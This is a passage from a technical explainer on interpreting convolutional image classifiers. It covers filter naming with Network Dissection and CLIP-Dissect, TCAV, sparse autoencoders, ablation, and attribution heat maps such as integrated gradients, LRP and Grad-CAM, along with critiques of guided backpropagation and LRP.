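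Individual filters are much better candidates for names than arbitrary directions, but a network doesn't need nameable filters to be accurate. The 2017 study compared the two by replacing the 256 activations in AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that no information was lost. The mixtures matched 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original activations. Yet when Zhou and colleagues retrained the final layers of such a network, it classified places almost as well from the mixtures (51.7%) as from the original activations (51.9%).

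Comparisons between networks need more caution. ResNet had the most distinct concepts and AlexNet the fewest, but Zimmermann and colleagues later found that people understood newer networks no better than GoogLeNet. The count also favours layers with many filters. Tripling the number of filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer raised the count without making the network more accurate. Relative to the number of filters in the layer, VGG had the most distinct concepts. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* also argues that matching a concept in Broden doesn't make a filter interpretable to a person.

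### Drawing names from a larger vocabulary

A filter that responds to something missing from Broden gets a wrong name or none. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed this limit with CLIP, a pair of networks for images and text. CLIP's training on captioned pictures gives a picture and its caption similar lists of numbers, so CLIP can score how well any word fits any image. The method needs no labelled pixels:

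1. Use CLIP to score every word in a list against every image in a collection.
2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the filter's average activation on each.
3. Choose the word whose scores across the images best match the filter's activations.

The results depend heavily on the similarity measure used in the last step. Cosine similarity, which compares the two lists of numbers as a whole, did poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the filter. A better measure is log p(t | B) − λ log p(t), where B is the set of images that activate the filter most, p(t | B) is how well the word t fits them, p(t) is how well it fits images in general, and λ is a weight. The second term keeps a word that suits almost any picture from being chosen every time. The version that worked best lets images belong partially to B.

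Output neurons can be used to test a naming method, because each should get the name of its class. On a ResNet-18 trained on places, CLIP-Dissect gave the exact class name for 58% of the 267 output neurons whose names appear in Broden, and Network Dissection did so for 44%. Neurons inside a network have no known correct names, so Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions of 500 random ones and found 65.5% a good match. They also note that the names are sometimes too abstract for the filter. CLIP-Dissect also averages over the feature map, which discards the position of the activation. If dogs in the collection usually stand on lawns, the method can't use position to tell a filter for dogs from one for grass.

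Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, took names for neurons from a knowledge graph, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. They studied 64 neurons in a dense layer rather than filters. For each neuron, they collected the images that produced at least 80% of its maximum activation and those that produced at most 20%. A program then searched for a description, such as "pillow, ceiling fan", that fitted the objects in the first group but not those in the second.

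Of the three methods, only this one includes a check on new images. Sen Sarma and colleagues searched Google Images for each description and accepted it if at least 80% of the pictures activated the neuron. Descriptions for 32 of the 64 neurons passed. For 29 of these neurons, a separate batch of matching pictures also produced significantly stronger activations than pictures for other descriptions. The other three, named after cars, plants and fields, failed this comparison. Some neurons that passed are not very selective. The "crosswalk" neuron had a median activation of 3.20 on crosswalks and 0 on other pictures, but for the "fence" neuron the figures were 3.07 and 1.61.

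### When one word is not enough

A filter or neuron that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic, and a single word for it will often be wrong. One of the accepted descriptions, for example, was "ironing board, shoe". Network Dissection makes such filters hard to notice because it keeps only the best match. In GoogLeNet, it found one filter that responded to both horses and dogs, which a broader word could cover, and another that responded to white ellipsoids and jets. A rule about the network that treats the second filter as a jet detector will fail on white ellipsoids such as eggs.

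The leading explanation for why one filter responds to unrelated patterns is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has filters by assigning each feature a combination of activations. In a network with two filters, for example, fur might produce the activations (1, 0), wheels (0, 1) and water (0.7, 0.7). The first filter responds to both fur and water, so neither word fully describes it. The pair of activations still identifies each pattern, as long as fur and wheels rarely appear together in the same place. On this view, a name should describe a direction in activation space, which has one axis per filter.

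### Testing a direction chosen in advance

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations to find a direction that represents a known concept. For instance, it might be trained to separate photographs with stripes from photographs without. If it succeeds on new photographs, the layer contains information about stripes. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, point out that the probe's success doesn't explain how the network uses this information, and that the network may not use it at all.

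Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a test of use, called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user supplies a set of example images of the concept and a set of random images. A linear classifier separates their activations in some layer, and the concept activation vector v is the direction of length 1 that points straight from the random side of the boundary to the concept side. Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x and h for the class score as a function of those activations. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is the directional derivative

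S(x) = lim [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v, as ε goes to 0.

S(x) is positive if a small step towards "striped" raises the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

Any set of images, even a random one, will produce some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time, and keep a concept only if its average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed this test. A concept can pass with a small effect if the effect is consistent. With 500 runs and a standard deviation of 0.1, an average score of 0.52 is clearly significant. The score also counts only the sign of each derivative, so a concept with a tiny positive influence on every zebra image gets the maximum score of 1.

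To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of cabs, zebras and cucumbers with captions written into the image. They measured how much each network relied on the captions by testing it on pictures without them. The TCAV scores closely tracked this reliance for both cabs and cucumbers. They also applied TCAV to a network that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. TCAV showed that the network's "mild" score was sensitive to a type of aneurysm more common in moderate cases, and the doctor they consulted wanted to reduce that influence.

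Because S(x) is a gradient, it describes only small changes. Suppose a layer's activations are the a, b and c of the three-region example, and the vectors for "face" and "grass" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). On the complete photograph, the gradient is (0, 0, 1), because slightly increasing the face or tail activation does not change the output. If every dog photograph shows both a face and a tail, the TCAV score is 0 for faces and 1 for grass, even though the face adds 4 points to the output when the tail is hidden.

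The vector also represents whatever separates the user's examples from the random images. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the top three were pinstripes.

### Finding directions without choosing concepts first

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks of. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of directions from the activations themselves. At each position in an image, the activations of all the filters in a layer form a vector x, and the autoencoder approximates it as

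x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ,

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction called a feature, and fᵢ(x) ≥ 0 is how active that feature is. There are more features than filters. Training minimises the squared error of the approximation plus λ Σ fᵢ(x), a penalty that keeps most features at zero. In the example with fur, wheels and water, describing water as 0.7 of the fur direction plus 0.7 of the wheels direction costs 1.4λ. Giving water its own direction, (0.7, 0.7), costs only λ, so the penalty pushes the autoencoder to separate the three patterns.

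Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to five early layers of GoogLeNet, with two to eight times as many features as filters. Earlier researchers had found filters that each detect curves at one orientation, with gaps between the orientations. Some of the autoencoder's features filled those gaps, which Gorton confirmed with synthetic curves drawn at many angles, a stronger check than looking at top-activating images. Another filter had puzzled researchers because it responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two features that each responded to one of the orientations and a third that still responded to both. With a higher sparsity penalty, the third feature became weaker and the other two stronger, which suggests that the third was an artefact. Gorton describes the work as a very early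 report based on examples, so it doesn't establish how often such splits succeed.

Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, studied later layers and replaced the penalty with a rule that only the 32 most active features may be non-zero. GoogLeNet's layers have parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the features concentrated in the 5×5 branches were mostly about animals. Some responded only to animals facing left or right, and features in later layers responded to particular kinds of dog. The evidence is again a set of selected examples.

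*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measured the features of a ResNet-18 more systematically, using the share of a feature's top images that belong to their most common class. This share rose noticeably when training gave more weight to reconstructing activations that already had a single meaning. The measure is biased because a good stripe feature would score badly if its top images were zebras, tigers and shirts.

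*Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) instead clusters the activation vectors from each class's training images and classifies a new image by which clusters its positions fall into. On photographs of 200 bird species, this method was 75.2% accurate using the last block of a ResNet-34, compared with 79.1% for the original network. Adding earlier blocks gave more detailed maps of the image but reduced accuracy to 52.8%. These accuracy figures do not measure the method's fidelity to the original network.

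The list of features an autoencoder learns can change with the autoencoder's size. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes feature splitting, in which one broad feature of a small autoencoder becomes several specific ones in a larger autoencoder. The list can also be incomplete. In *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how well features reconstruct activations in language models and image generators, though not in CNN classifiers. In two language models, the larger of the existing public autoencoders reproduced 71% to 77% of the variation on average, while a new design reached 95% to 97%. The missing part may still be important to the network.

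Most researchers name features by looking at the images that activate them most strongly. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that this can fail for features that aren't confined to one part of an image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead gives a vision model a blank white image, artificially switches on one feature, and has a language model describe the result.

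### What it takes to show that a filter detects something

"This filter detects airplanes" can mean three things, each of which needs its own evidence: that the filter's activations overlap with airplanes in the images used to name it, that it separates airplanes from other things in new images, or that the network uses it to recognise something.

One filter in the VGG-16 network was named "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. The 2020 study by Bau and colleagues then tested it on ImageNet, whose photographs had not been used to train the network or name the filter. A threshold on the filter's highest activation separated airplanes from everything else with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%, so the name also fits the filter's response to new images. But balanced accuracy gives airplanes and non-airplanes equal weight, and only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes.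 If the filter is right on 85.6% of each group, only about 1% of the ImageNet photographs above the threshold show an airplane.

Ablation tests whether the network uses a filter by forcing the filter's output to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Earlier work found that a filter's preference for one class poorly predicted its importance for overall accuracy, and concluded that studying such filters might mislead. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. Removing one filter from a network with 365 place classes lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but greatly lowered accuracy for one class.

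Bau and colleagues extended this to groups of filters. They ranked the 512 filters by how much the removal of each one hurt the recognition of ski resorts on training images, then measured the effects on other images. Balanced accuracy for ski resorts changed as follows:

| Filters removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
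| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 filters lowered accuracy over all classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The other scene classes showed the same pattern on average. The four most important filters for ski resorts were named "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree", which are all things often found at ski resorts.

This is good evidence that the network relies on those filters, but it doesn't prove that the names are right. A filter that responds to any large white surface could get the name "snow", and removing it would still make the network worse at recognising ski resorts. The same study found a more direct link between name and effect in a CNN that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 "tree" filters erased more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. A classifier outputs only scores, so the comparable test is whether removing the "snow"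 filter affects the scores for snowy photographs more than those for other white ones.

An ablation that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. In the three-region example, suppose one filter detects the face and another the tail. Removing either filter leaves the score at 5, but removing both lowers it to 1.

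## Heat maps computed from gradients and activations

Names and visualisations of a filter describe how it behaves over many images. Understanding why a CNN classified one particular photograph as a dog requires a local explanation, most often a heat map. Every heat map displays an attribution, a number for each pixel or region. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution relative to a baseline. For a network F, an image x and a baseline image x′, usually black, an attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of pixel xᵢ to F(x).

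Many heat maps show a pixel's sensitivity, which is how fast the class score changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter, rather than its contribution, which is how much of the score it accounts for. The two differ even in a linear model. If the score is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, then x₁ has the higher sensitivity (3 against 1), but x₂ contributes more of the 8 points (5 against 3). In a CNN, the sensitivities are still unambiguous, but there are many ways to divide the score among pixels that interact, which is the main reason so many methods exist.

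### Gradients and their variants

The simplest heat map is the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues computed it in the same paper in which they visualised classes. If f is the class score, the value for pixel i is

Mᵢ = max |∂f(x)/∂xᵢ|,

where the maximum is over the pixel's three colour values. One backward pass through the network gives the whole map. Simonyan and colleagues also used the maps as a starting point for outlining the object, without training a separate network for that task. Because of the absolute value, the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise the score or lower it.

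Gradient times input is a first attempt at measuring contributions:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's value by the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel. In a ReLU network, these products are the terms of the linear formula that gives the score near the image, so they add up to the score minus the formula's constant. In a linear model without a constant, they are the inputs' exact contributions to the score. In a CNN, the constant can make up most of the score, and gradient times input does not attribute it to any pixel. A pixel with the value 0 always gets an attribution of 0, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark.

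Gradient maps of CNNs tend to look noisy. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over n copies of the image, each with different random noise εₖ added to its pixels:

a = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εₖ).

Noisy copies of an image usually fall into different activation regions, so averaging their heat maps suppresses anything specific to one region. But the average describes a neighbourhood of the image rather than the image itself, and the user sets the size of that neighbourhood by choosing the amount of noise.

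Guided backpropagation gives much sharper pictures by combining the gradient's rule for ReLUs with the deconvnet's. It passes a signal back through a ReLU only if the ReLU was on and the signal is positive. *Striving for Simplicity*, which introduced the method, reports that it works equally well with and without the pooling switches that a deconvnet needs. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains that negative signals are dropped because they come from parts of the image that lower the activation the user wants to visualise. The result is not the gradient of any function, so neither sensitivity nor contribution describes it exactly.

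### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one variable, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), to show that the gradient can be zero for an input that affects the output. When x increases from a baseline of 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the gradient at x = 2 is zero because the function is flat from x = 1 onwards. This problem, called saturation, is common in CNNs when the input contains more evidence for a class than the classification requires.

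Integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up gradients all the way from the baseline to the image. The path is a straight line, along which every pixel fades in at the same rate:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt.

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 during the first half of the path and 0 during the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change in the output. In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total to within 5% of the correct value.

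They chose the method because it satisfies a set of axioms, not because its maps looked good. They had concluded that no experiment they could think of separated the errors of an attribution method from the errors of the network, or from the effects of feeding it unnatural images. The axioms are:

- Sensitivity: if the image and the baseline differ in one feature and have different scores, that feature gets a non-zero attribution.
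- Dummy: a feature that the function does not depend on gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions.
- Completeness: the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′).
- Linearity: if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions.

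Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up a function's rate of change along a path gives its total change. It implies the sensitivity axiom and gives users a way to check the approximation: if the attributions add up to a value far from F(x) − F(x′), m is too small. Any other path from the baseline to the image satisfies every axiom except possibly symmetry, as long as no pixel reverses direction. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that only the straight line always satisfies symmetry too.

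This does not prove that integrated gradients is the only correct attribution, because averaging over several paths can also satisfy all six axioms. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, while Shapley values, which average over every order of adding the features, give 0.5 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives the method from several different sets of axioms, which strengthens the case for it. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that every such result fixes the class of attributions and the path in advance.

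One application was a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The attributions were concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions. They were positive around each lesion's edge and negative inside it, which suggested that the network relied on the boundaries. A map of absolute gradients could not have shown this difference in sign.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, divides the score one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the class score as the "relevance" of the output neuron. Each neuron then hands its relevance down to its inputs, and the total has to stay the same in every layer. If neuron k has relevance Rₖ, and its input i has activation zᵢ and weight wᵢₖ, the basic rule gives that input the share

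Rₖ · zᵢwᵢₖ / Σⱼ zⱼwⱼₖ.

An input that feeds several neurons adds up the shares it gets from all of them. Relevance passes through a ReLU unchanged.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, with activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −2. The inputs contribute 6 and −2, so the neuron's value is 4. If its relevance is 2, the first input gets 2 · 6/4 = 3 and the second gets 2 · (−2)/4 = −1. These shares add up to the neuron's relevance of 2.

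The basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5.9, a relevance of 2 turns into shares of 120 and −118. The ε rule reduces this problem by adding a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero. The αβ rule instead normalises the positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and −β, where α − β = 1. In the same example, α = 2 and β = 1 give shares of 4 and −2. With α = 1 and β = 0, known as the z⁺ rule, the first input gets the whole relevance of 2 and the second gets nothing.

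The choice of rule is largely a matter of experience. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, while the z⁺ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogLeNet. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) describes a composite that some researchers recommend as best practice, with the basic rule in the dense layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. Bach and colleagues left the choice open by defining LRP as a set of constraints rather than an algorithm, and they showed that a rule can keep the total constant and still be meaningless. One of their examples gives every pixel a relevance with the same sign as the score, so no pixel can count against the class.

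Signed relevance can be informative when a network confuses similar classes. Bach and colleagues computed the relevance for the class "6" in a small dense network given a handwritten 2. The lower part of the digit counted in favour of a 6, but the upper arc, which a 6 doesn't have, counted more strongly against it. They note that the evidence for a 1 includes the absence of the horizontal bar that would make the digit a 7. For some of their networks, they therefore scaled the pixels from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, so that the empty background could contribute.

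### Class activation maps

The methods so far trace a score back to individual pixels. Class activation mapping, or CAM, stops at the last convolutional layer, where a filter is more likely to respond to something like a face than to an edge. It requires a network that averages each of the last feature maps into a single number and computes the class scores directly from those averages. Leaving out the bias, the score for class c is then

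f_c = Σₖ wₖ · (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aᵏᵢⱼ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ [Σₖ wₖAᵏᵢⱼ],

where Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of filter k at position (i, j), Z is the number of positions, and wₖ is the weight of filter k for the class. Swapping the two sums is the whole method. The expression in square brackets is the heat map, and its average over all positions is exactly the class score.

Many CNNs have dense layers after the last convolution, so no single weight connects a filter to a class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with an average gradient:

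1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps Aᵏ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every activation in those maps.
3. Average the gradients over each map to get its weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂f_c/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the weighted maps and set negative values to zero: L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

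For two filters with weights of 0.5 and −1, the fourth step looks like this:

```
feature map 1   feature map 2   weighted sum   after ReLU
3 0             0 2             1.5 -2         1.5 0
1 0             0 0             0.5  0         0.5 0
```

The top right position has a negative value, which is evidence against the class, so the final ReLU sets it to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only evidence for the class, because positions with negative values probably belong to other objects in the picture. Without the ReLU, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class. On a network that meets CAM's requirements, Grad-CAM gives the same map as CAM, apart from a constant factor and the removal of negative values.

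On a photograph of a dog and a cat, Grad-CAM highlights only the dog for "boxer" and only the cat for "tiger cat", while guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for both classes. But Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, because the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has only 14×14 positions for an image of 224×224 pixels, or one value for each block of 16×16 pixels. Published maps show smooth blobs only because they have been enlarged. Each activation also depends on an area of the image much larger than the block it is drawn over, so even CAM's exact division of the score among positions in the last layer is not an exact division among pixels.

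Selvaraju and colleagues tested how well the maps locate objects by drawing a box around the largest bright area and comparing it with a box drawn by a person. Counting only the network's top class, Grad-CAM on VGG-16 failed on 56.5% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 61.1% for plain gradients. CAM failed on 57.2% and needed a modified network, which misclassified 33.4% of the photographs, compared with 30.4% for the unmodified one. Locating the object is an imperfect test of an explanation, because a network may rely on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which part of the attribution fell on the leaf.

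Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to recover fine detail. Other variants change the weights. Grad-CAM++ gives positions within a map different weights to cope better with several objects of the same class. LayerCAM uses a separate positive gradient for each position, which makes earlier, finer layers usable. Score-CAM takes its weights from the network's scores for masked copies of the image, without using gradients.

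### The three-region example

The methods give very different results on the three-region example, where the complete image scores 5. The table uses the ReLU form of the function, 4(a + b) − 4·ReLU(a + b − 1) + c, and a baseline with all regions masked. The Grad-CAM values are for a network with one filter per region in its last convolutional layer, where a, b and c are the sums of the three feature maps.

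| Method | Face (A) | Tail (B) | Grass (C) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| LRP, basic rule, ignoring biases | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| LRP, z⁺ rule | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

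The gradient is (0, 0, 1), as it was for TCAV, because the face and the tail are redundant. Integrated gradients starts from the masked image. Until the regions are half visible, a + b is below 1 and the gradient is (4, 4, 1). After that, it is (0, 0, 1). Averaging the two halves gives (2, 2, 1), which sums to 5. Approximating this with five steps gives (1.6, 1.6, 1), which sums to 4.2 instead of 5, so five steps are too few. With 25 steps, the sum is 4.84.

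Both results are correct. The gradient describes the effect of small changes to the complete image, and integrated gradients divides up the 5 points gained between the masked image and the complete one. Mistakes come from reading one as the other. The face and tail have a gradient of zero, but the network still uses the dog, since masking both would lower the score by 4 points. The face has an attribution of 2, but masking it alone would leave the score unchanged, and adding it to a fully masked image would raise the score by 4. A path that reveals the face first, then the tail and then the grass would give attributions of (4, 0, 1), which also add up to 5.

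Like the gradient, Grad-CAM misses the face and tail here, because the saturation happens after the last convolutional layer. SmoothGrad highlights them only because the noise pushes a + b below 1 in about 8% of the copies. With half as much noise, a + b would almost never fall below 1.

Guided backpropagation fits neither reading. It discards the signal of −4 that reaches the ReLU because the signal is negative. In the ordinary gradient, that signal cancels the 4 points that the face and the tail each get from the other term. Guided backpropagation's result also depends on how the function is written. The formula 4 − 4·ReLU(1 − a − b) + c gives every image the same score as the original, but its ReLU is off when all regions are present, so guided backpropagation gives (0, 0, 1). The result from LRP's basic rule changes even more, from (2, 2, 1) to (0, 0, 5), because the grass is the only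 active input left to receive the relevance. Integrated gradients still gives (2, 2, 1).

These are violations of implementation invariance, and Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a similar pair of networks to show that LRP violates it. For someone studying a network's mechanism, it is reasonable that an explanation depends on the internal computation. This dependence is a problem for someone who only wants to know which pixels affect the output, since two training runs could produce networks that compute the same function in different ways.

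Changing only how LRP treats biases changes its result. In the first formula, the ReLU has a bias of −1. If the basic rule treats this bias as another input, the bias receives 4 points of relevance and the regions get (0, 0, 1), the same as gradient times input. The two match because, as Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) note in *When Explanations Lie*, the basic rule always equals gradient times input in networks made only of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling.

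### Does guided backpropagation explain the decision?

Guided backpropagation became popular because its maps look convincing, with crisp outlines of the object and little background. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the maps look this way because the method partly reconstructs the image, regardless of the network's prediction.

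Their proof concerns a network with one convolutional layer, one dense layer and random weights. Let y be a patch of the image, wᵢ the i-th filter, and vᵢ the weight that connects the filter at that patch to the class score. For that patch, guided backpropagation computes

Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · y > 0.

Guided backpropagation sums the filters that are active at an image patch y, weighting each by max(vᵢ, 0), where vᵢ is the filter's weight in the class score. Each active filter points at least slightly in the direction of y. In every other direction, random filters are as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so with enough of them, everything except y cancels and the sum is a copy of the patch. The copies fit together into the image. The ordinary gradient weights the filters by vᵢ instead, so the positive and negative weights cancel and leave only noise.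 The choice of class affects only the vᵢ, so it hardly changes the guided map.

The effect requires small filters. For a 3×3 filter on a colour image, about a thousand filters are enough to make the error small. In the experiments, a random CNN with 64 filters reconstructed a photograph of a cat better than a random dense network with 70,000 hidden neurons.

Nie and colleagues found similar behaviour in a trained VGG-16, whose weights are not random. Its filters pass on edges and discard many plain patches, which explains the clean outlines. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, maps for two randomly chosen classes differed far less with guided backpropagation than with plain gradients. When a tiny change to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a busby, a kind of fur hat, the gradient map changed considerably but the guided map stayed almost the same. Trained convolutional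 layers followed by random dense layers also gave nearly the same guided map as the fully trained network. This evidence is strong enough to rule out using guided backpropagation to find out why a network chose one class over another. The same problem affects Guided Grad-CAM, whose fine detail comes entirely from the guided map.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, accept the reconstruction and extend the theorem to other methods, including LRP with the z⁺ rule. The theorem holds for any random weights that favour no direction, not only for normally distributed ones. They argue, however, that the maps are still informative when read as a picture of the information the network uses rather than as a score for each pixel. In a trained VGG-16, for example, leaves and branches disappear from the map of a bird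 because they do not activate neurons in the later layers.

To test this interpretation, they fed the guided maps back into a ResNet-18 as if they were photographs. For some images, the network's output stayed close to its output for the original, and for others it changed sharply. The network had classified the original images more accurately in the first group. Using the maps this way is reasonable, but it means accepting the main point of Nie and colleagues, because a picture of surviving information is not an attribution to a class.

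### How relevance rules lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found a related problem in several LRP rules, with a different cause. The z⁺ rule never assigns negative shares of relevance, so passing relevance through one layer means multiplying it by a matrix without negative entries. The product of many such matrices is usually close to a rank-1 matrix, which turns every input vector into a multiple of the same output vector. The final map therefore looks nearly the same whatever relevance the method started with.

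A small example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that every layer has two neurons, and each hands 60% of its relevance to the neuron below it and 40% to the other one. One class starts with the relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1):

| Layers passed | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.48, 0.52) |
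| 3 | (0.504, 0.496) | (0.496, 0.504) |

After three layers, the two classes have almost the same map. If the shares were 150% and −50%, the total would still be constant, but the difference between the classes would double with every layer. Negative relevance therefore preserves information about the class, though it can also amplify noise.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in VGG-16 and ResNet-50 by starting with random relevance vectors and checking how similar they became as they were passed back through the network. For the z⁺ rule, the αβ rule with its most common settings, and several related methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical. The problem does not affect LRP's basic rule, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated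 gradients or Grad-CAM. It also does not affect DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a reference image and lets positive and negative contributions mix.

The composite rule helps only partly. On VGG-16, the dense layers can make whole areas of the map brighter or darker depending on the class, but the details within each area stay the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the composite rule did not solve the problem. Sixt and colleagues accept that this may not matter for every application. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for example, low-level features may be enough to predict the disease, and the image has no second object to confuse with the first.

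In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, including several of LRP's inventors, reply that a good explanation should not change completely when the later layers are randomised. If the early layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the later layers cannot respond to it either, so the lake should have a low attribution in every map. They also found that LRP and guided backpropagation were clearly better than gradients and integrated gradients at identifying regions that lower the score when replaced with a blurred copy.

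The argument about the lake is sound, but it explains only why irrelevant regions stay irrelevant. Early layers respond to both the cat and the dog, but a map for "cat" should still separate them. Zheng and colleagues also explain the good results with blurred regions less favourably, arguing that the maps highlight pixels that activate many neurons and that removing those pixels will disrupt almost any decision.

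Zheng and colleagues dispute one prediction of the rank-1 theory, that no change to the last layers can affect the map. Random weights in those layers had left the maps mostly intact, but setting nearly all the weights to zero removed much of the maps' content, so those layers have some effect. This does not make the z⁺ rule suitable for comparing classes, because deleting almost all of a layer is a far more drastic change than choosing a different class to explain.

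### Networks with built-in attribution

Some CNNs are designed so that the attribution is part of their computation. The averaging layer that CAM requires was an early step towards this. In B-cos networks, a layer responds weakly to inputs that do not line up with its weights, so training tends to align the weights with patterns that distinguish the classes. For any image, the whole network reduces to a single linear transformation, whose weights provide the heat map.

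Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, present a simpler design, FA-CNN. It assigns each class its own group of feature maps, about six per class in the larger versions, and keeps the order of the feature maps the same through all 24 layers. If X is the output of one layer, layer L computes

ReLU((1 − 1/L)·X + (1/L)·tanh(F(X))),

where F is an ordinary convolutional block. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, each layer can make only a limited change to what it receives. At the end, the network averages each group over all its maps and positions to get a value for the class, without any dense layer.

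In this network, the gradient of a class value is the same positive constant for every activation in the class's own group and zero for all others. Grad-CAM therefore reduces to averaging the group's feature maps, apart from scale, and a single forward pass gives the heat maps for all classes. Users can also follow how a map develops from layer to layer. On a photograph of a stork, the early layers responded to both the bird and the grass, but the response to the grass faded after about the ninth layer.

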